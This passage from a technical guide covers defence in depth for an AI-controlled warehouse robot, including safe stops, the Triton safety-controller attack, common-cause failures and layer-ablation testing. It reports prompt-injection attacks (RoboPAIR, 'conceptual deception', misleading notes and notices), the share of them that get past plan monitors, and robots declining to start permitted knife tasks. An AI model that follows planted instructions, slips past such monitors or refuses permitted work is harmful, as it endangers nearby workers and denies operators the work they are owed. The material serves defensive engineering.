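To stop the robot from full speed, the safety controller first lets the drives brake it and removes motor power once it has stopped, because cutting the power immediately would leave the wheels rolling freely. If the robot isn't slowing as it should, the controller cuts the power early and applies mechanical brakes. Springs close these brakes unless an electric current holds them open, so a broken wire or an empty battery stops the robot instead of disabling the brakes.

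The builder can work out the speed limit from the energy of an impact, ½*mv*². Sabouri calculates 225 joules for a 50-kilogram robot at 3 metres per second and considers that enough to cause severe injury. If the example robot weighs 200 kilograms with its load, it has the same energy at 1.5 metres per second, and 25 joules at 0.5 metres per second. The injury also depends on the type of contact, since a hard corner hurts more than a padded bumper and a person trapped against a shelf can't move away. Feng and colleagues point to the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which lists the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate from a robot working alongside people.

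These functions shouldn't share a computer with the model even if nobody attacks the robot. A VLA model can use up the processor's time, a faulty driver can freeze the operating system, and an update can change a speed limit by mistake. Any of these could disable a limit on the same computer just when the model's behaviour becomes dangerous. Like the monitors, the functions need their own sensors.

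The supervisor's stop command can stop a robot at the other end of the building, but it doesn't count as an emergency stop, because the people beside the robot need a button that works without a network.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

A wheeled robot can usually brake safely in an aisle, but cutting a walking robot's power on a staircase makes it fall, which endangers anyone below. Its fallback controller therefore needs to be nearly as capable as the controller it replaces, which makes it hard to keep the fallback simple enough for engineers to check fully.

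*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoid robots that do flips, an extreme case because a robot can't freeze in mid-air. The researchers trained one controller to complete the flip, one to abandon it and land on the feet, and one to fall while protecting the head and hands. During the flip, two small networks estimate the robot's chance of avoiding a fall over the next second, one for continuing the flip and the other for landing on its feet. The robot continues the flip while the first estimate is high enough, then tries to land, and falls deliberately only as a last resort.

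In simulations with strong disturbances, the robot's head hit the ground in 27.7% of flips without this system and in 1.6% with it. The share of completed flips dropped only from 62.1% to 59.6%. Head impacts were more common when the system had only one of its two fallbacks. The robot fell least often with only the landing controller, in 7.4% of flips, but hit its head in 5.0%. With only the protective fall, it hit its head in 2.0% of flips but fell in 40.4%.

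The controller in charge succeeded in 15 of 18 trials on a physical robot. That rate is impressive for a flip but far below what a safety function needs, and there is no proof for any of the three learned controllers. Ju and colleagues also set out to protect the robot, but a fall that spares its head may still injure a bystander, so a walking robot needs clear space around it as well as a good way to fall.

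For a robot arm, the safe state depends on what it is holding. Suppose the example robot is lifting a crate above a worker's head. Spring-applied brakes in the joints can hold the arm up without power, but a gripper that opens when it loses power would drop the crate. A gripper that stays shut would hold the crate, but if it had closed on somebody's hand, it would keep squeezing. The example robot's gripper therefore stays shut without power but has a limited grip force and a mechanical release that a colleague can pull.

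Even when an arm has nothing in its gripper, moving back from a hazard is sometimes better than holding still. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four responses to a movement near the terminals of a battery. Stopping and holding position gave a task completion rate 28 to 30 percentage points lower than moving back, and was no safer. A barrier filter gave a rate of hazardous events 9 to 14 percentage points higher than moving back, probably because its minimal corrections leave the arm close to the danger, where the next wrong movement begins. These results come from one kind of hazard and shouldn't decide the response for arms near people, since an arm that backs away from one person may hit another.

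The builder can settle the safe state for each situation in advance.

| Situation | Response of the example robot |
|---|---|
| Person too close, gripper empty | Brake the base, hold the arm still, then remove motor power |
| Crate held above shoulder height | Brake the base, hold the arm with its brakes, and lower the crate only when the scanner shows clear space below |
| Arm presses against a person | Stop, then move back a few centimetres along the path it came by |
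| Model fails in front of a fire exit | Brake, then roll at 0.25 m/s to the nearest marked bay if the way is clear |
| Suspected intruder on the main computer | Ignore all further movement lists, brake, and wait for a technician |

Some of these responses require the robot to move after something has gone wrong. Each movement needs power, a working sensor and a program that somebody has checked, so the builder allows only a few such movements. If any of the three is missing, the robot brakes where it is and sounds a horn.

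### Attacks on the safety controller

The functional safety standards that Feng and colleagues name, such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, address hardware failures and software errors. An attacker can still defeat a safety controller that meets every requirement for random faults, for instance by logging in with default credentials like those disclosed in 2020.

The best-known attack on safety controllers took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. Attackers gained access to an engineering computer that could program the controllers and used it to load malware, which security researchers named Triton. FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, reported that some controllers shut the plant down after a check comparing their redundant processors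 failed. The shutdown exposed the attack.

Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' exact aim is still uncertain. With control of the safety system, they could have stopped the plant at will or prevented a shutdown during a real emergency. The redundant processors were designed to detect hardware faults and only happened to reveal the attackers' mistake. More careful attackers might have avoided detection by loading matching code into all of them.

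The Triconex controllers also had a physical key switch that blocked new programs unless it was turned to the programming position, but it was in that position during the attack. On the example robot, a switch like this also cuts power to the motors while it is in the programming position, so nobody can run the robot with the key left there. The safety controller accepts changes only through a cable from a service laptop that never joins a network. It then displays a short code calculated from its settings, and a second technician compares this with the code on the approved list.

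An attacker who can't disable the safety functions may try to trigger them instead. Someone with a laser could create a false obstacle and stop the robot in front of a fire exit. The safety controller has to treat the obstacle as real, and the robot can't roll to a marked bay while its scanner detects a blocked path. The base therefore has a hand lever that releases the brakes, so two workers can push the robot out of the way.

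## Judging whether the layers fail together, and what each one costs

The braking rule on the motor computer and the protective stop on the safety controller both rely on the example robot's distance scanner. If dust covers the scanner's window, both protections can fail to detect the same person, even though they run on separate computers. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several protections at once.

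According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, engineers have studied common cause failures for almost five decades without agreeing on a definition. The nuclear industry defines them as failures in which two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, because of a shared cause. The components can break at different times and still meet this definition. For example, a monitor that an intruder switched off last week is still in a failed state when the same intruder sends a dangerous command today.

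### How a shared cause changes the joint figure

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of the attacks on some path. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1% of those attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The earlier estimate that a misleading flyer gets through once in 1,000 attempts relied on this assumption.

The beta-factor model drops it. The model divides each layer's misses into a share β that comes from a cause common to all the layers, and a remainder that is the layer's own. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains the central assumption, which is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If each layer misses a fraction *q* of attacks, the fraction that gets past all three is approximately

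β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³.

If half of each layer's misses have the shared cause, the chance that all three layers miss together is 0.05 + 0.05³, or about 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers. The basic model leaves out the second term because it is so small.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three layers miss | All four miss, if the builder adds another |
|---|---|---|
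| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A fourth layer cuts misses to a tenth if the layers are independent, but barely reduces them once β reaches 10%. The builder then gains far more by removing the shared cause.

According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model became the usual choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The standard has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β, but the checklist concerns hardware, so it can't be used to estimate β for a VLA model and its monitor. The beta-factor model is also too pessimistic when a cause defeats two layers but leaves the third working.

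However, even the 5% is optimistic against an attacker, because it is an average over many attempts and the shared cause is present in only one in twenty. An attacker who discovers that low evening sun blinds the camera all three layers depend on will wait for the evening, when nearly every attempt will succeed. An attacker who doesn't know the cause can keep trying, and at 5% per attempt has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore want tests to search for the worst combinations of pose, layout and lighting instead of averaging over them, because a fixed set of attacks underestimates the risk.

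### Shared causes in the example robot

The builder can look for shared causes of failure by asking, for each part, account and data source, which protections would stop working if it failed or an attacker controlled it.

| Shared cause | What it can defeat together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera | The VLA model, the detector that reads its internal values, the map behind the plan monitor | Detect people with the scanner as well |
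| Distance scanner | The braking rule and the protective stop | Wire a different kind of sensor to the safety controller |
| Main computer | The model, the safety filter, the learned monitors | Keep braking and speed limits on other computers |
| Administrator account | Release signing, permission files, monitor settings | Give these tasks to different people with separate keys |
| Supplier | The motor computer and safety controller, if both run one maker's firmware | Buy them from different makers |
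| Training data | The model and its failure detector, if no recording shows a gloved hand | Record separate scenes for the detector |
| World model | The choice of a movement and the check on that movement | Check against measured distances |

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the scene will change after a movement. The example robot doesn't need one, but a builder might add one to compare possible movements and then reuse it to check the chosen movement. Suppose it predicts that a worker will keep walking when she has stopped. The robot chooses a path through where she is standing, and the check approves the path because it relies on the same wrong prediction.

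Liu and colleagues conclude that protection against false predictions of safety must be independent of the world model that makes them. Otherwise the monitor and the controller can rely on the same corrupted representation of the scene or the same overconfident estimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that they can also share sensors, clocks and authority over the robot. It recommends working out which component could still detect, interrupt or recover from an error, instead of adding a monitor by default.

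The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To measure one, researchers would have to record the predicted risk, the monitor's decision and the actual outcome for each movement. Liu and colleagues know of no public benchmark that provides all three.

Monitors also differ in how independent they are of the model they check. SAFE reads the VLA model's internal values, whereas *RoboMonitor* describes a monitor that runs separately from the controlling model and uses images from several cameras. Errors inside the model therefore can't cause this separate monitor to fail too, but a camera fault could affect both if they use the same cameras.

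Monitors can complement each other if they detect different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One measures how much the model's proposed movements change over time, to catch erratic behaviour. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, to catch smooth movements that don't accomplish the task. According to this work, these two categories may not cover every failure.

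### Separately written programs can share mistakes

A builder might try to make layers independent by having different people write them. Software engineers call this idea N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the results hides one team's mistake. *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, which limited the method's use. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. A robot builder could easily have a language model write three versions of a braking rule.

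In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

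Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so copying from a classmate is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

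The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson stress that it doesn't prove N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what the experiment did.

The result means a robot builder can't multiply the miss rates of two protections just because different teams wrote them. If a specification omits people who kneel below the scanner's beam, three teams that follow it will write three braking rules that omit them too. But the experiment doesn't give a β for robots, because its programs all solved the same problem, while a robot's layers do different jobs and may therefore share fewer mistakes.

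Testing whether the layers fail together requires many staged attacks. By the rule used for the acceptance trials, the builder would need about 3,000 attacks without a joint miss to show that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

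### A complex controller with a simple guard

For one kind of design, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the parts fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a complex channel A beside a very simple channel B, where either can bring the system to a safe state. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it had no faults, while its second system was hard-wired and much simpler.

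For channel A, *p*_A is the probability of failure on a given occasion when the system needs it. Channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", which means only that it will never fail in the critical way, however long it runs. For B, *p*_B is the probability that the channel is not perfect. A difficult occasion makes A more likely to fail, but it can't make B's design any more likely to contain a fault. Therefore

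P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A · *p*_B.

The formula gives an upper limit because Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

People who assess a real system don't know these probabilities exactly, and a misunderstood requirement could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate number *C*, the probability of a fault common to both:

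P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) · *P*_A · *P*_B,

where the capital letters stand for the assessors' best estimates. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *P*_B is 1 in 100, which gives about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until *P*_A and *P*_B were each 1 in 10,000, the total would only fall to about 1 in 100,000, because *C* would still be there.

A VLA model acts continuously instead of waiting for an emergency, and Littlewood and Rushby have a second formula for that case. The rate of dangerous failures is at most

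*M* + *F*_A · *P*_B,

where *F*_A is the controller's own failure rate, *P*_B is the probability that its guard is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures from anything the two share.

Suppose the example robots together make ten dangerous movements a day, a rate that the 300 acceptance trials couldn't rule out. In one of every twenty, a stack of crates hides the person from both the camera and the scanner, so *M* is 0.5 a day. If *P*_B is 1 in 100, the other term is about 0.1 a day. The builder should therefore spend the next week improving the view around the crates, because further checks of the braking program could remove at most a sixth of the total.

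This analysis strongly favours a simple braking rule as the guard. The same calculation doesn't work for a learned monitor, because nobody could plausibly call a large neural network perfect. The analysis also leaves out hardware faults and assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance. If an intruder can reprogram the guard, a proof of the original program no longer applies to the robot.

### What each protection costs

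Liu and colleagues recommend measuring a defence's drawbacks by the harmless actions it blocks, the time the system takes to recover, the extra computing it needs and the loss of task success. The builder also has to consider how people get access, how quickly software can change and how much new software each layer adds.

An accurate check can be too slow to use inside a control loop. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-grid protection relay that works in 4-millisecond cycles. One method of detecting faked recordings uses the faint trace that the mains frequency leaves in a recording, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is at least 3,750 relay cycles. The method can still help to authenticate an operator's command outside the control loop, just as the example robot's plan check runs outside the braking loop. *Towards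 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that builders specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor.

Monitors use computing power that the model also needs. If the example robot's model needs 100 milliseconds for one movement sequence, a monitor that compares ten sequences adds 52 to 121 milliseconds, at the rates the SAFE study measured. At full speed, the robot travels another 8 to 18 centimetres in that time. A second computer for the monitor avoids this delay but costs money and uses battery charge.

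**False stops and missed attacks.** Suppose a monitor's strict setting catches 90% of dangerous movements and causes 20 false stops a day, while a more relaxed setting catches 80% and causes two. If the fleet makes one dangerous movement every ten days, the strict setting catches one more of them every 100 days but causes 1,800 more false stops. At 50 seconds each, those stops add up to 25 hours of lost work. Most warehouse operators would accept that to prevent a crushed hand, but perhaps not to prevent a damaged crate. Staff may also start to ignore a monitor that is nearly always wrong, which this calculation leaves out.

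Littlewood and Rushby discuss two airliner incidents that show how both kinds of error can cause harm. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. An independent computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

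In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A robot could fail in the same way if its monitor dismissed a very high wheel speed as a sensor fault while the robot was rolling out of control down a ramp.

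**Strict access and emergency access.** A login that keeps out an intruder also delays a worker whose colleague is trapped. The example robot therefore requires no login for controls that only stop it or make it let go, such as the red button, the gripper's release and the brake lever. Moving it under power requires a personal account. The builder can measure this trade-off by timing a rescue drill with a dummy. A prankster can stop the robot repeatedly, which is annoying but much less serious than requiring a login to release someone.

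Security teams want to install patches quickly, but safety assessors want approved software left unchanged. At two minutes per trial, repeating the 300 acceptance trials takes ten hours, and 3,000 trials would take 100 hours. Running the safety controller on a separate computer eases the conflict, because patching a network service on the main computer doesn't alter the controller's approved program. When a patch has to wait, the builder can switch off the flawed service or park the robots. Hatami and colleagues advise designers to decide, before choosing any defences, how much downtime they can accept for security updates.

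**Each added layer gives attackers more software to target.** Monitors need code, updates and access to data. If each additional program independently has a 2% chance per year of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one of five has a flaw is almost 10%. The damage depends on the program's rights. An intruder who takes over a monitor that can only raise alarms can stop the robot or hide an attack, but one who takes over a monitor with full rights controls the computer. Monitors also fail without an attacker. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts among the causes, and recommends that local protection keep working when remote services fail.

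### The case for fewer, simpler layers

These results support a serious case against adding layers. Three complicated monitors that share half their misses let 5% of attacks through, while one simple guard with a 1% chance of being imperfect may do better alone. Engineers can read all of the simple guard's code, it raises fewer puzzling alarms, and it gives an intruder less to attack. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower the reliability of hardware because it adds components that can fail. Littlewood and Rushby value pairing a complex channel with a simple one partly because it forces designers to remove unnecessary functions.

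A simple guard can enforce only simple rules, so it can't prevent some harms, such as a misused account sending the robot to block a fire exit. It may also reduce how much work the robot can do. If it were the only protection, the builder might have to limit the robot to a crawl wherever people could appear. Littlewood and Rushby don't recommend using the simple channel on its own, since their calculation depends on a good complex channel beside it.

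For preventing injuries from collisions and crushing, the case for simplicity is stronger. The builder should buy an independent guard against these injuries before any learned monitor. A further layer is worth its cost if it covers a path that the existing layers can't, or if its misses have different causes from theirs. A second monitor that uses the same camera usually meets neither condition.

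### Choosing layers on a limited budget

Suppose the builder can spend the equivalent of 100 working days on protecting the fleet. The figures below are illustrative and include the cost of equipment, converted into days.

| Protection | Cost in days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Closed services, separate network zone, personal accounts | 15 | Buy |
| Signed software and updates | 10 | Buy |
| Middleware permissions | 15 | Buy |
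| Model acceptance tests | 15 | Buy |
| Motor computer and safety controller, with scanner and speed limit | 30 | Buy |
| Radar sensor wired to the safety controller | 15 | Buy |
| Learned failure detector on the main camera | 15 | Leave out |
| Plan monitor with its own language model | 15 | Leave out |

The first five protections take 85 days. They cover different attack paths and include one simple guard outside the main computer. The remaining 15 days are enough for only one of the last three. The builder can leave out the plan monitor because the fixed task list and a short program with a signed map of forbidden areas already prevent most bad destinations.

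That leaves the radar and the failure detector. Suppose that on 100 occasions the model moves towards a person and the scanner misses that person, and that the radar would catch 80 of them and miss 20. The detector catches 90% of the model's errors when the camera image is good, but none when glare or dirt hides the person. If glare or dirt causes half of the errors, the detector catches 45 of the 100 and misses 55. The radar is therefore the better purchase, even though the detector has the higher advertised rate. The figure of 45 is generous, because it assumes that every alarm comes in time to stop the robot.

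The choice between the detector and the radar depends on the share *s* of errors that begin with a bad camera image. The detector catches 0.9 · (1 − *s*) of the cases, which exceeds the radar's 80% only if *s* is below about 11%. The builder can estimate *s* by reviewing recordings of the model's errors near dummies and counting how often the camera image didn't show the dummy. If the count is 3 in 100 and the alarms come early enough, the builder should buy the detector.

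The choice would also change if the robots worked only in aisles closed to people. The radar would then prevent few injuries, while the detector could still save crates and working time.

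## Testing the whole defence and keeping it valid after updates

The builder has bought several protections for the example robot and tested most of them separately. Those tests don't show whether, when an attack gets past one protection, another will stop it in time. To find out, testers have to stage complete attacks and measure what the robot does.

### Removing one layer at a time

Each test starts from one of the attack paths traced earlier, such as a misused cloud account or a misleading notice. The testers run the attack against the complete defence, then switch off one layer and repeat it from the same starting scene. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which describes this method for business software, calls the resulting table a "marginal contribution matrix". For each layer and each safety measure, it gives

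contribution = result without the layer − result with all layers.

Some layers cannot be switched off, so the testers bypass them instead. They bypass the network protection by connecting a laptop inside the robots' zone and giving it a valid login. For the middleware rules, they give their own program the VLA model's keys. For the model acceptance tests, they install a model that those tests would have rejected. They remove the safety controller only in simulation, or with the robot's wheels raised off the floor and its arm disconnected.

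Removing one layer at a time can give a misleading result when two layers do the same job. Suppose the testers make the model drive the robot towards a dummy 200 times in each of these configurations. The figures are illustrative.

| Switched off | Runs in which the robot hits the dummy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Braking rule | 0 |
| Protective stop | 0 |
| Both | 31 |

The formula gives each layer a contribution of zero, although together they prevent 31 collisions, so the testers must also remove layers in pairs. Five layers give 16 configurations: one complete, five with one layer missing and ten with two missing. Testing six attack paths with 100 runs per configuration would take 9,600 runs. This is feasible in a simulator, but at two minutes per run it would take 320 hours on a real robot, so the physical tests cover only pairs of layers that do similar jobs.

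### What to measure

| Measure | How the testers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Physical outcome | Force sensors in the dummy, and the smallest distance between dummy and robot |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the attack to the first alarm |
| Time to safe state | Time from the start of the danger until the robot reaches the safe state chosen for that situation |
| Wrongly approved actions | Share of dangerous commands that a layer lets through |
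| False stops | Stops per day during harmless work |
| Loss of normal work | Difference in completed tasks per hour with the layer on and off |

Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly the hardware safety interlocks respond, and how often and how quickly the fallback routine succeeds after testers inject a fault. Liu and colleagues want evaluations to count cases where a model predicted that behaviour would be safe but it turned out to be unsafe. Testers should count these wrong approvals even when nobody would have been hurt, because a later layer may have prevented the injury.

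The times come from an external camera with its own clock, since an intruder on the main computer could alter the robot's records. The measured times also have to match the design. At full speed, the robot should come to a stop 0.96 seconds after an obstacle comes into range, which is 0.21 seconds of reaction time plus 0.75 seconds of braking. If it takes 1.2 seconds, the reaction or the braking is slower than the builder assumed, even if the robot didn't hit the dummy.

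The testers also shouldn't keep to a fixed list of attacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, calls for tests against adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to the defence. The choice of attack can greatly affect the results. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RoboGuard, the plan monitor described earlier, cut the success rate of an automated attack called RoboPAIR from 81.11% to 31.11% in one set of tests. But with RoboGuard in place, "conceptual deception" attacks still succeeded 94.44% of the time. Testers should therefore be told which layer stopped them, so that they can adapt their attack and try again.

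### Published tests of several layers

Few studies have tested several protections together on a real robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did so with a robot arm that general AI models controlled step by step. It adds three checks, called gates, which review the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pouring movement just before it happens. A separate, fast model scores all three from the camera images. The AI model that plans the movements receives the same written safety policy as the gates.

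The 13 physical tasks included a request to put a phone into water and a written note intended to redirect the robot. Each AI model attempted each task once without LEASH and once with it. People judged the outcomes and counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| AI model | Harmful runs, without → with LEASH | Safe successes, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
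| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

No harmful runs in 13 is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. Across the first four models, harmful runs fell from 12 in 52 to none in 52, which is hard to attribute to chance, although all four faced the same 13 tasks. In simulation, with 276 runs per configuration, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero, but Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%. The checks lengthened the average simulated run by only 1.66% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

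The two tasks that the first four models never completed safely were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many of these runs, the robot didn't begin the required movement. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely refused such tasks. Testers need to measure both harm and task completion, because a robot that refuses to work near people does no harm there but doesn't complete its tasks either.

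The study doesn't establish how much each gate contributed. Zhu and colleagues chose not to remove the components one by one because that would have taken thousands more runs. They examined the recorded decisions instead. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the planning models refused the rest. But a record of what a gate blocked doesn't show what the robot would have done without that gate. The safety policy may also explain part of the improvement, because the models didn't have it in the runs without LEASH.

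All three gates use the same scoring model, images and policy, so one mistake could cause all three to fail. They also don't protect the network or the middleware. Part of the harm that remained with Grok 4.7 came from unstable movement, and in physical trials the robot hit the table and the wrist camera. Speed and force limits near the motors would address that more directly than another review of the plan.

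Temel (2026), in *CT-SAFR*, removed layers one by one, but only in a simulated warehouse. A language model wrote out its reasoning and proposed actions for a robot. One layer checked the logical structure of the reasoning, another checked the action against physical rules, and a consistency check compared five separate attempts at the same problem. The last layer, a display for the human operator, did not affect the rates below.

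| Checks in use | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Physical rules | 9.3% |
| Structure and physical rules | 12.7% |
| Structure and consistency | 9.2% |
| Physical rules and consistency | 5.8% |
| All three | 2.4% |

The complete system did best and completed 94.7% of tasks, compared with 91.2% without any checks. But adding the structure check to the physical rules apparently raised the unsafe rate from 9.3% to 12.7%, which shouldn't happen with a check that only rejects outputs. The difference could come from noise, or from new errors when the model tried again after a rejection. A builder would have to explain this result before trusting the rest of the table. Temel also calculated the system's 4.6% false-alarm rate from the separate layers, assuming they err independently. Temel didn't systematically test resistance to prompt injection. A patent application covers the architecture,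 so a test by others would carry more weight.

A removal test can also expose an attack that one type of check will never catch. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) consider a delivery robot that reads a false notice and takes a package to the wrong room without hitting anything. Their defence combines a safety check with an authorisation check, which compares each action with a signed description of the mission. In one test set, the safety check alone let through all 11 unauthorised actions. Adding the authorisation check blocked all 11 and still allowed all seven harmless actions. In a separate test, two language models followed a false instruction in 109 of 240 trials, and the authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't yet run the defence on a robot or with ROS 2.

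### What the research leaves out

These gaps are common in the wider research. Gong and colleagues screened 290 papers for their review and kept 96. For the AI model itself, their list of representative security studies has 25 on risks and only seven on defences, six of which try to make the model more robust. For the rest of the robot's internal systems, most defences monitor or correct the robot while it works, and very few strengthen the middleware. The list is a selection, so the counts show where researchers have concentrated but don't measure how well robots in service are protected.

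Gong and colleagues find that most defences act where the harm appears instead of where it starts. For example, a monitor may block a dangerous movement but leave the poisoned model in place, where it can produce another. Many defences also rely on a monitor that attackers can't tamper with, or on full access to the model's weights, which a builder who buys a closed model doesn't have.

The reviewed studies mostly use their own tests and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Few calculate how much a defence reduces the robot's normal work, and most test only in simulation or on a narrow range of robots. Lee and colleagues add that robotics has no benchmark that keeps the learned model fixed and varies the protections around it. Such a benchmark would show how much of a robot's safety comes from the model and how much from the protections.

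### A test plan for the example robot

Gong and colleagues propose testing at several levels, from written answers and plans to simulation and real movement. The example robot's model produces movements directly, so its testing begins with simulation. The numbers below are a starting point for a small team.

| Stage | Tests | Pass if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 runs per attack path with all layers on, then 100 for each removal | No harmful contact with all layers on | A harmful contact occurs with all layers on |
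| Fenced robot with dummies | 50 runs per path with all layers on, then selected removals at 0.25 m/s | No harmful contact, and stopping distances within 10 cm of the simulation | The robot moves after an emergency stop, crosses a marked line or makes a movement nobody can explain |
| Supervised operation | One robot in one aisle for 30 days, at up to 0.5 m/s, with an attendant beside it | No contact, at most one false stop a day and at least 90% of the normal work rate | The robot touches anyone, or only the last layer prevents it |

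After a stop, the team finds and corrects the cause, then restarts the stage from the beginning, because continuing the count would hide the failure among later successes.

If none of 3,000 simulated attacks causes harmful contact, the estimated upper limit on the rate of such contact is about 0.1%, but only for attacks like those simulated. Fifty physical runs are too few to give a useful limit, so they are mainly for checking the simulation. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, which kept to its path only in simulation, would have failed the physical runs.

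Stop conditions also have to apply before the tests. Zhu and colleagues excluded one model, GPT-6 Luna, from their physical tests because it moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials.

The testers run no attacks in the last stage because people are present. One robot doing 50 tasks a day completes 1,500 tasks in 30 days. If no contacts occur, the upper limit on the rate of ordinary contacts is about 0.2% per task, but this result sets no limit for attacks. The operator can then add robots one aisle at a time and keep counting tasks and contacts.

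### Which changes require new tests

Every test result depends on conditions such as the model version, the camera position or a dry floor. If the builder records these conditions with each result, anyone who changes one of them can look up which results no longer apply.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed VLA model | Acceptance tests, all simulated attack paths, fenced stage |
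| Patch to a service on the main computer | Port scan, message delays, remote stop command |
| New permission file | Search for routes around the limiting component, forged commands |
| Moved or replaced camera | Camera trials, misleading scenes |
| New scanner or radar, worn brakes, heavier crate | Stopping distances, protective stop, all runs with a dummy |
| New settings or software in the safety controller | Every safety function, fenced stage |
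| New shelves, floor, lighting or task | Changed scenes, blind corners, stopping distances |

A new model needs the widest set of tests because it changes how many dangerous proposals the other layers have to catch. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ROSClaw, which checks a robot's actions against set limits. AI models differed by a factor of up to 4.8 in how often they proposed actions outside those limits. If a limiter misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000 and a new model makes 4.8 times as many such proposals, 4.8 times as many will get through the unchanged limiter.

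The builder installs each release on one robot first. At 50 tasks a day, that robot needs six days to complete as many tasks as there were acceptance trials (300). The builder then installs the release on five more robots, and finally on the other 14.

### Rolling back and keeping records

If the new release causes a contact or doubles the number of false stops, the robot returns to the previous release. It has to restore the model, monitor thresholds, permission files and settings together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new thresholds.

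The robot can't return to a version below its stored minimum. Before raising that minimum, the builder therefore needs a plan in case a release fails later, such as parking the robots until a corrected one is ready. Technicians roll back the safety controller separately, at the robot.

Gong and colleagues warn that robots often lack the records needed to explain an accident, such as the history of model updates and a trace of what the software did. The example robot records the following:

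- the version and hash of every program, model and settings file
- each task and the account that sent it
- each proposed movement, the movement carried out and the layer that changed it
- alarms, stops, restarts and manual interventions
- camera images from the ten seconds before and after an alarm.

The robot's movement records take up 144 megabytes over a ten-hour day, at 200 bytes per movement and 20 movements a second. Raw images from one camera at the same rate would take up about two terabytes and record everyone who walks past, so the robot keeps only images linked to an alarm. It sends the records to a separate computer that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The safety controller keeps its own list of stops, which a technician reads through the service cable.

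### Isolating the fleet after a compromise

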